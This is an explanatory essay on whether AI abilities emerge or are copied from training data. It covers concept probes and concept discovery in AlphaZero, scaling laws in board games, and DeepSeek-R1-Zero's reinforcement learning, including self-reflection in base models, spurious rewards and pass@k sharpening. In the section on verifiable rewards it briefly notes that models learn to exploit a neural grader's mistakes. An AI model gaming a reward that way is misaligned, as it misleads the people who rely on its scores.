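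The chess program Stockfish 8 scores a position by combining separate scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. McGrath and colleagues used each of these scores as a concept, along with the total, and wrote 116 more concepts themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They took positions from 100,000 human games, trained the probes on up to 100,000 of these positions and tested them on others. AlphaZero itself was trained without human games.

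For concepts with a numerical value, a probe's score is r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2021) reports an r² above 0.75 for probes that predicted Stockfish's total score from the activations after ten layers of a network trained for 64,000 steps or more. Probes did much worse on the raw board and on an untrained network, so the information became readable through training.

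Many concepts became easier to read through the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth. Threats and material imbalance became easier to read at first and then harder, perhaps because the network uses them for some later calculation and then drops them. Whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move became steadily easier to read through all the layers, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without its search. Some concepts, including the number of pawns on squares of the bishop's colour, were hard to read in any layer.

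McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe detects a correlation, so it cannot show whether the network represents king safety or something that merely tends to accompany it.

Another of their experiments comes closer to showing how the network uses a concept. They predicted its evaluation of a position using only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights in this formula had settled close to the values that chess books give the pieces in three separate training runs. The network received the location of every piece as input, so counting them took no learning, but it had to learn their relative values from the results of its games.

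### When the concepts appeared

Training lasted a million steps, each an update based on 4,096 positions. Many concepts were barely readable in the network until about step 32,000, then quickly became easier to read. Material influenced the network's evaluations first, and its influence grew mostly between steps 10,000 and 30,000. King safety, threats and mobility became important only from about step 32,000 onward.

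Opening play changed just as fast. For the first 25,000 steps, the network gave all 20 possible first moves roughly the same probability. It then adopted e4, which moves the king's pawn two squares, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of its training. Four popular replies to e4 together started with 20% of the probability, as any four of 20 equally likely moves would, and had 80% by step 60,000.

All-or-nothing scoring, which Rylan Schaeffer proposed as the cause of sudden jumps in language models' abilities, doesn't explain these results well, because probabilities and r² can both change by small amounts. How abrupt the change looks depends on whether it is compared with the whole run or with the training completed so far. Steps 25,000 to 60,000 make up only 3.5% of the run, but the network's total training more than doubled in that period. The timing also depends on the settings, such as how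 often a newer network takes over the self-play games.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that learning the value of pieces helped AlphaZero learn openings, because a sound opening brings a tangible advantage only once the network can tell that winning a piece matters. Similarly, in hide-and-seek, ramps became useful to the seekers only after the hiders had learned to build forts.

### Five centuries of openings

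McGrath and colleagues compared the development of AlphaZero's first move with human games recorded since the fifteenth century. They measured the variety of first moves by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of each move. Twenty equally likely moves give an entropy of 4.32 bits, and a single move played every time gives 0. AlphaZero's entropy fell from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86. In human play, it rose from 0.33 bits in games before 1800, nearly all of which began with e4, to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century.

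This comparison is a bit unfair to humans. AlphaZero's record begins with random play, but nobody wrote down the first games of medieval beginners, and the database of human games has only 135 from before 1800. The noise that DeepMind adds during self-play also keeps some probability on every move. Still, the two histories clearly differ, though both led to many of the same openings.

The training runs also differed from one another. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black's two main replies on the third move are moving the rook's pawn to a6 and the Berlin Defence, which brings out a knight. Experts long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the top level, and many now consider the two equally good. In two of four training runs, AlphaZero gave the Berlin about 90% of the probability, and in the other two it gave a6 nearly as much. The runs therefore differed on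 a choice that, as far as anyone knows, makes little difference, though they produced similar values for a rook.

### Abrupt skills and smooth strength

A burst of basic knowledge might also bring a jump in playing strength. McGrath and colleagues played saved versions from one training run against each other. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the version from step 16,000. The version from step 64,000 beat the 32,000-step version with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss. In a larger set of games from chosen openings, the 64,000-step version was about 350 Elo points stronger than the 32,000-step version, and the 128,000-step version was about 140 points stronger than the 64,000-step version.

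Kramnik studied games between these versions before seeing the other results. He thought the 16,000-step version evaluated material crudely and the 32,000-step version evaluated it soundly. The next improvement was in king safety. By 128,000 steps, the program could predict which attacks would work, and would sometimes accept a sacrifice, defend and win.

So strength rose very fast while the basic concepts were forming, and then more slowly. With only four versions to compare, nobody can tell whether the rise was smooth in between. Studies of smaller games have far more measurements. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained hundreds of AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row on a board with rotating quarters. When both players have had ample training, one with N₁ parameters can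 expect this score against one with N₂:

E = 1 / (1 + (N₂/N₁)^α)

The exponent α was 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. A network twice as large as its opponent should therefore score about 65%, and one ten times as large about 88%. The same formula held for training compute, with an exponent of 0.55 in both games, provided each agent had the best network size for its compute budget. The trend flattened only near perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) had already fitted a simple curve to AlphaZero agents playing Hex that held across board sizes.

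A player's rating could rise smoothly even if the player learns each skill suddenly, because a rating averages over many games and situations. For example, if a player learns a hundred skills at different times, and each adds ten Elo points, the rating climbs in steps too small to notice. Some researchers explain the smooth improvement of language models in the same way, and propose that models learn the most frequently needed skills first.

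Neumann and Gros later tested that explanation on AlphaZero agents. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that agents predicted results best in the positions that came up most often, even though these early positions are the hardest to solve by calculation. This order fits the explanation, but the sudden steps remain unconfirmed because errors grew gradually from common positions to rare ones, with no sharp line between learned and unlearned. The change was probably gradual because positions aren't separate skills, and what an agent learns in one helps in others.

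In checkers and in Oware, an African board game, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Neumann and Gros found that the largest networks had improved on common but unimportant positions near the end of the game, at the expense of important earlier ones.

The evidence for smooth gains in strength and abrupt gains in skill comes from different games. The smooth curves also compare many agents, while the bursts occurred within single runs. Together they show that a steady rise in rating doesn't imply that every skill developed steadily.

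### Searching for concepts without names

A probe can find only concepts that someone thought to look for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had but people lacked.

They began with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Whatever separates the two versions must have come late in training, so it is less likely to be elementary. In each position they ran AlphaZero's search and took the line of play it preferred, along with a line it had considered and rated clearly lower. They recorded the network's activations after each move t in both lines, z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for the other. Then they looked for a list of weights v, the "concept vector", by solving

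minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every t

The first part keeps the weights small and mostly zero. The second requires the preferred line to score at least as high as the other after every move. For example, suppose a layer had only three activations, (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) in the other. The vector v = (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 5 and 3, so it picks out something the preferred line has more of. A further condition has to exclude v = 0, which satisfies every inequality. Schut and colleagues also reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero's plans avoid.

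The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tests the method on concepts that people had already labelled. It reports that adding a little of a known concept's vector to the network's activations made the network better at puzzles on that theme. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because changing the activations changed the play.

Most of the vectors found by this method were useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each concept, they collected positions that fitted its vector. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions. They trained it to copy the final version's move probabilities in some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A concept counted as teachable if the student improved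 more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter measured novelty. Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and as many from AlphaZero's own games. From each set of activations they calculated a list of basic patterns that can be added together to rebuild the others. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k patterns in each list:

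novelty = (error using human patterns) − (error using AlphaZero patterns)

They kept a concept only if this number was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 original vectors would pass both filters.

"Novel" here means only that a pattern of activations fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, when both are run through a network that learned from AlphaZero's games. The score can't rule out that a grandmaster has had the same idea. The two sets of games also differed only modestly overall. In the last layer before the network splits into its two outputs, AlphaZero's positions produced 8,269 independent patterns and the human positions produced 7,857, about 5% fewer.

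### One position

In one of the test positions, a grandmaster playing White developed a bishop to e3, a natural move that helps control the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead. Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. This leads to the same position as the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

One line that AlphaZero calculated shows the difference. Once the bishop is back on e3, Black castles. White's knight takes a knight on d4, a pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes the pawn. Black then moves a knight to g4, which opens a bishop's attack on the queen. White leaves the queen where it is and takes the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. According to Schut and colleagues, White is still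 better, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. If the bishop had gone straight to e3 and the pawn had stayed on its starting square, the same sacrifice would lose.

After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and said that the pawn on h6 gives White's pawns a target. Provoking a pawn weakness is an old idea, as Schut and colleagues say, and so is sacrificing a queen, but provoking a weakness to prepare a queen sacrifice whose benefits emerge slowly may be new. The sacrifice is one of several branches in AlphaZero's calculations, though, and not its main line.

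A second position for the same concept involved a quiet queen move, followed by a pawn advance in front of White's own king. It's hard to say what the two positions have in common. Schut and colleagues describe plans that improve one's own pieces, restrict the opponent's and exploit tactical weaknesses, but this could describe a lot of good chess. They concede that their explanation may not fully capture the concept.

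### Teaching grandmasters

Four leading grandmasters took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four per concept in each of three phases. They first tried the puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published results don't link scores to named players.

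| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The fourth change was published as +6, which would fit 7 correct out of 16. Altogether the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The player who studied the concept with the bishop move solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

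All four improved, which is encouraging, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it significant. By the usual formula, eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 extra puzzles can't give a standard error below about 0.3. As a cruder check, if the lesson had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more rises out of ten changes would still happen about 5% of the time.

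The bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. Schut and colleagues also trained the student network on random positions, which effectively served as a control, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions or took both tests without a lesson in between. The players may simply have learned that the right answer in this experiment tends to be a strange, quiet move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that top players already look for unobvious moves. Practice with the format could also have helped, and the new puzzles may have been easier, though puzzles were assigned to phases at random. The player with the lowest first score gained most and the one with the highest gained least, as one would expect if luck played a large part in the first round.

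Matching AlphaZero's moves is also an imperfect measure of playing well. In the third phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. In one puzzle, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw when Black could have played on without risk. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", because a human opponent might have made a mistake if the game had continued.

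Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It gives some evidence that AlphaZero's games contain ideas that top players can pick up from examples, but it doesn't establish that the players learned these particular concepts or that the concepts were new to chess.

### Likeness without copying

McGrath and colleagues' finding matters more for the training-data objection and has firmer evidence behind it. AlphaZero trained on no human games, yet its network came to value the pieces much as people do, and the researchers could detect many other human concepts in it. A system's resemblance to human thinking therefore doesn't prove that it copied people.

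How much a resemblance counts can be put in terms of odds:

odds of copying after seeing the likeness = odds before × P(likeness if copied) / P(likeness if not copied)

The probability that independent learning would produce similar piece values is close to 1, since three training runs out of three arrived at them without anyone to copy. Finding those values in another program would hardly change the odds that it had copied. The Berlin Defence was the favourite in two runs out of four, so sharing that preference could at most roughly double the odds. A resemblance that independent learning would produce once in a thousand runs could raise them up to a thousandfold. Details that the task itself doesn't favour, such as a misprint from a popular opening book, are therefore better evidence of copying.

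Some similarities between AlphaZero's play and human play don't require learning. In human chess and Go, the popularity of openings follows Zipf's law, under which the n-th most common item appears in proportion to 1/n^α. Neumann and Gros found the same pattern in the positions of AlphaZero's games, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. It also appeared when moves were random, because a game that branches at every turn spreads its positions out in roughly this way. Someone who looked only at human games could easily mistake the pattern for a sign of human taste.

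The argument has limits. McGrath and colleagues searched for human concepts in positions from human games, and most of the patterns they found in the later layers remain unexplained, so nobody knows how human-like the network is as a whole. Chess also pushes any strong player towards certain ideas, because a player who gives away rooks will lose. Many subjects people write about don't push them towards particular ideas in this way.

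Convergence also doesn't show that a particular system didn't copy. If a language model values a rook at five pawns, its training text almost certainly included that figure, so copying is likely even before anyone looks at its play. AlphaZero's example shows only that the resemblance itself adds little evidence of copying.

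## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the return of the training-data objection, 2025

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to solve problems in mathematics, programming and logic by rewarding correct answers. At that stage of training, DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Both the model's name and the argument for building it recall AlphaGo Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that examples of human thinking limit a model to the level of those examples, and that a model without them might find better ways to solve problems. DeepSeek released the report in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version later that year.

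AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, but R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text. That model's training data was 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. A sceptic can therefore argue again, as with PaLM's Bengali, that a surprising behaviour came from the training text.

### Rewards without worked solutions

DeepSeek's prompt told the model to write its reasoning between a pair of tags and then answer. A program compared the final answer with a known one, or ran the model's code against tests, and rewarded the model if the answer or code was correct. The model also received an equally weighted reward for using the tags correctly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. DeepSeek chose not to have a neural network grade the reasoning, because models tend to learn to exploit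 such a grader's mistakes.

A program can compute both rewards without checking whether the model reviewed its work. By the test from the first section, DeepSeek did not reward self-checking itself, although it did ask for some kind of reasoning through the prompt and the tags.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a variant of PPO, which OpenAI used for hide-and-seek. PPO needs a forecast of how well things will turn out, and with language models this usually comes from a second network about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without the forecast by comparing several answers to the same question. Each training step goes as follows:

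1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program gives each answer i a reward r_i.
3. For each question, a formula turns the 16 rewards into advantages: A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r), where std is the standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping limits each change, as in PPO. A small penalty also discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

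Ignoring the reward for tags, suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58.

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
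| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

If only one of the 16 answers sampled for a question is right, GRPO strongly reinforces it. But if all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so GRPO depends on a model that already gets some answers right.

DeepSeek also tried and abandoned a tree search modelled on those of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and the team struggled to train a value network good enough to guide the search. R1-Zero was therefore trained without the kind of search that gave AlphaZero better moves to learn from.

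### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, generating about 5.3 million answers. Over that training, its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers, the trained model scored 86.7%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

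R1-Zero's answers also became much longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared it with its base model on 500 MATH questions. The average correct answer grew from 621 characters to 4,965, and the average incorrect one from 1,039 to 8,206.

Much of the new text looked like self-checking. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. But Liu and colleagues found that the answers had also grown about eightfold in length, so these words may not have become more common per line of text.

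The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an example from partway through training, in which the model breaks off from an equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and starts the problem again. DeepSeek called this an aha moment for the researchers too, and the phrase became shorthand for the idea that reinforcement learning had taught a model to reflect.

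The timing of the surge in "wait" may be partly due to DeepSeek's training settings. The surge came at about step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens. The team attributes a jump in both answer length and accuracy to that change.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning. Nobody had rewarded this, and it made the answers hard to read. DeepSeek suspects the cause was that the base model's training text was mostly in those two languages. When the team later rewarded a smaller model for keeping to one language, its mathematics scores stayed about the same and its programming scores fell slightly. Mixing languages evidently reduced the model's reward little or not at all, so training did not remove it.

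DeepSeek's next and better-known model, DeepSeek-R1, is poor evidence of what reinforcement learning does by itself. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained it on thousands of examples that human annotators and another model had helped rewrite in a conversational first-person style. The company warns that the model's vivid style mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

### Self-checking in base models

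DeepSeek's own account of the training data gives some support to the training-data objection. It acknowledges that the base model's data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". Some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

To test whether a model needs to have seen other AI systems reason, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from August 2024. That was a month before OpenAI released o1, the first of the current type of reasoning model. The trained version solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions. The improvement can't have depended on copying o1, but the model could still have copied people, who also check their algebra in writing.

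Liu and colleagues gave the 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base and several other base models. They used both a list of phrases and a second language model to find self-reflection in the answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced a fair amount of it. One answer contained "Aha!", and another "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Qwen models often wrote "double-check", while Llama models often wrote "think again", probably because their pretraining text differed.

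R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but it is less clear how much this helped. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This comparison could understate the benefit of reflection, since a model may recheck its work mainly when it is going badly.

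*First Try Matters* (2025) instead varied the amount of reflection in the training data, training models to imitate answers with between one and six reflections while keeping the total amount of training text the same. Models trained on more reflections were more accurate and wrote longer answers. Models can therefore benefit from examples of reflection, and can learn to reflect without reinforcement learning.

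In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), the company Essential AI tested whether self-correction appears during pretraining. Its researchers gave problems to 40 copies of OLMo-2, a family of open models, saved at different points in pretraining. Each problem came with a flawed line of reasoning, usually followed by the word "Wait", and the researchers checked whether the model could still reach the right answer. With six sets of problems, there were 240 combinations of model copy and problem set. The model recovered from someone else's error at least once in 231 of them, and from an error of its own at least once in 154.

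The "at least once" standard is easy to meet when a set can contain 9,000 problems, and the researchers counted every right answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned the error. Better evidence is that accuracy on the problems with planted errors rose with the amount of pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76. A 7-billion-parameter model already corrected some errors in mathematics, code and logic after 198 billion tokens, about a twentieth of its pretraining.

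Still, the researchers usually supplied the "Wait", whereas R1-Zero had to produce it unprompted when going back was worthwhile. Base models could evidently recover from mistakes to some extent, but this experiment does not show how much reinforcement learning improves the timing of their attempts.

### How much of the change came from reinforcement learning

Some of the change attributed to reinforcement learning comes from how it is measured. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model popular in attempts to reproduce R1-Zero, averaged 33.1% across five mathematics tests when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question, but 7.9% when they used R1-Zero's prompt. Reinforcement learning raised its score to about 40%. Most of the 32-point gain over the lower score recovers what the model lost through an unsuitable prompt. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included question-answer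 pairs in the pretraining text.

The growing length of answers may also be partly an artefact. In the version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analysed, training divides each answer's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens each have an advantage of −0.58, each token in the longer one receives a quarter of the penalty that each token in the shorter one does, so the model can drift towards long wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a small Qwen model did about as well and its wrong answers were much shorter.

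It's unclear how far this bias applies to R1-Zero, because the formula in DeepSeek's report doesn't divide by length. The bias also favours shorter correct answers, yet R1-Zero's correct answers grew eightfold in length, so longer reasoning probably did help it.

### Tracing answers to their source

If a base model already checks its own work, reinforcement learning didn't create that behaviour, but this doesn't show which text it came from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models themselves so they could trace the models' behaviour to its source. The training data included three sets of solved problems, each in a recognisable format. Two sets had solutions written as code, in different styles, and the third had solutions in ordinary prose. They then applied reinforcement learning with grade-school word problems and tracked which format the models used.

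A model with 150 million parameters switched to writing nearly everything in one format within its first pass through the problems, and its accuracy rose fastest at the same time. In most runs, the model settled on the format that had been most accurate at the start, even if it wasn't the most common. One model began with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in the other, and ended up using the second almost exclusively.

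There were exceptions. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first code format in pretraining, the model started with a similar mix of formats but settled on that one, and ended up less accurate. A model with a billion parameters came to use mostly prose, which had been its rarest format. Reinforcement learning was clearly selecting among formats the model had seen in pretraining, though not by any simple rule.

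After training on the easy problems, the billion-parameter models also did better on harder ones from MATH, a result that the term "echo chamber" doesn't fully describe. One model's score rose from 33.4% to 43.6%, so it had gained more than a preferred format. The models that improved most had been pretrained on data that included problems similar to those in MATH. The formats are also much easier to trace than a way of reasoning, and these models are far smaller than DeepSeek's.

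### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

If reinforcement learning mostly builds on what pretraining supplies, the same training should work differently on different base models. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found a clear difference using Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started out equally bad at the game. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

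Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the habit appears in some successful answers, so Llama's training had fewer examples to reinforce.

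They tested this explanation by teaching Llama the habits before its reinforcement learning. Llama trained briefly on sample solutions that displayed them, written by another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After reinforcement learning, it did as well as Qwen. When the samples contained empty reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30 to 35%, so extra length alone was not enough. Samples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

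Changing the pretraining text had a similar effect. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that were rich in these habits, trained Llama on them, and again found that it improved as Qwen had. Liu and colleagues got smaller but consistent results with the same Llama model, averaged over five mathematics tests:

| Extra pretraining for Llama-3.2-3B | Before reinforcement learning | After |
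|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| Mathematical web text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| Mathematical web text, then questions with answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The last row shows that a base model's test score can be a poor measure of what the model has learned. The model in that row scored close to zero at first but improved the most.

These experiments are the best evidence for the objection, because the researchers changed what the model had read and the effect of reinforcement learning changed with it. They also show that reinforcement learning contributed to the result. The samples with wrong answers contained no correct solutions to copy, yet Llama learned to solve the puzzles. When Llama had seen all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Qwen at first checked its work with comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later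 it simply tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

The list of useful habits depends on the task. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied the same scheme to a range of open base models, but replaced working backwards in the list with going through cases one by one, because working backwards had little relevance to its problems.

### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially even when its rewards were random or went to incorrect answers, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts. This strange result suggested that the reward might hardly matter.

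A random reward carries no information about which answers are right. If a coin toss decides each reward, a good answer is as likely as a bad one to get a positive advantage, and over many groups the advantages average to zero. Any lasting improvement must come from the model or the training algorithm.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the test questions were already in the model's pretraining data. Reinforcement learning might then only bring out memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* supports this view with a study of the network's layers, but it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the paper sets out to show, since a model that had learned to solve the question would produce the same pattern.

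*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation, based on training questions that its authors believe were not in Qwen's data. They argue that with random rewards, clipping mainly changes how widely the model's answers vary. If a model already tends towards correct answers, making it more consistent could raise its score without teaching it anything.

Both explanations may be partly right, and both make results from Qwen models alone hard to interpret. Before crediting the reward with an improvement, researchers should check that a random reward doesn't produce the same one. The Qwen results don't show that R1-Zero learned nothing from its rewards, since it had a different base model. Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain its scores, because it solved 88.1% of the problems in a 2024 Chinese mathematics olympiad that postdates the base model's training text.

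### Where the comparison with AlphaZero breaks down

During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero, like AlphaZero, generated its own attempts and received a reward based on the outcome, with no demonstrations to imitate. But its starting policy had already been trained on human data, whereas AlphaZero's was random.

R1-Zero could not have started from random weights in the same way. When two random players play Go, one of them still wins, so even the first games provide something to learn from. A random language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. All 16 answers in every group would be wrong, so every advantage would be zero and the model would not improve. Pretraining doesn't guarantee success, though. DeepSeek's early attempts with two smaller models brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME.

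R1-Zero's base model was already writing passages like the "aha moment" before reinforcement learning began, having trained on text in which people do the same. The case against the "aha moment" therefore has more behind it than resemblance, which is all that would support a claim that AlphaZero copied its piece values from people. Self-checking in R1-Zero is not emergent in the sense used here, even though DeepSeek never rewarded it directly. Reinforcement learning made it more frequent and probably more useful. Whether it also let the model solve problems that the base model couldn't is a separate question, which *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) examines by allowing many attempts at each problem.

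## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model, 2025–2026

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will usually fail it in a test that allows only one. If reinforcement learning raises that rate to nine in ten, the test score rises sharply, although the model could already produce a right answer. Researchers call this sharpening, meaning that training increases the frequency of answers the base model sometimes gives, without adding new ones. A model might instead learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before, as AlphaZero did, but single-attempt scores can rise in either case, so they don't show which one happened.

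### Many attempts at each problem

The usual way to separate them is to let the model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability p = 0.01 of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1% with one attempt and 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, with 256. A large number of attempts, k, can therefore reveal abilities that a single attempt would almost always miss.

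Sampling exactly k answers gives a noisy result, so researchers sample a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate how many of the possible sets of k answers contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 5, then 56 of the 252 possible sets of 5 contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 78%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

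Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves each in 10% of its attempts, while the trained model always solves the first and never the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's expected score is 50% and the base model's is 10%. With 64 attempts, the base model's rises to 99.9%, while the trained model's stays at 50%.

### Crossing curves

Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models trained with RLVR with their starting models, giving both the same prompt without worked examples. Other teams had trained the models for mathematics and programming, and Yue and colleagues trained one for problems with diagrams. The mathematics models started from Qwen and Llama base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and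 the tests covered six sets of problems. The models for programming and diagrams started from models that had already learned to follow instructions.

The trained models led with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a trained model's lead of nearly 30 points disappeared as k grew.

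The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. On the AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not.

Yue and colleagues also used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They held back another 821 for testing.

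| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, but by the end the model solved about 58 fewer of the 2,000 within 256 attempts (pass@256). Most of the improvement after step 150 was limited to the training problems, while pass@256 kept falling on both sets.

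The loss of coverage is much smaller than the gain in reliability, and it isn't inevitable. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms on the same problems, three slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 of 69.1% on the test set. None of the six raised it by as much as one percentage point, which is better evidence for sharpening than the loss of coverage is.

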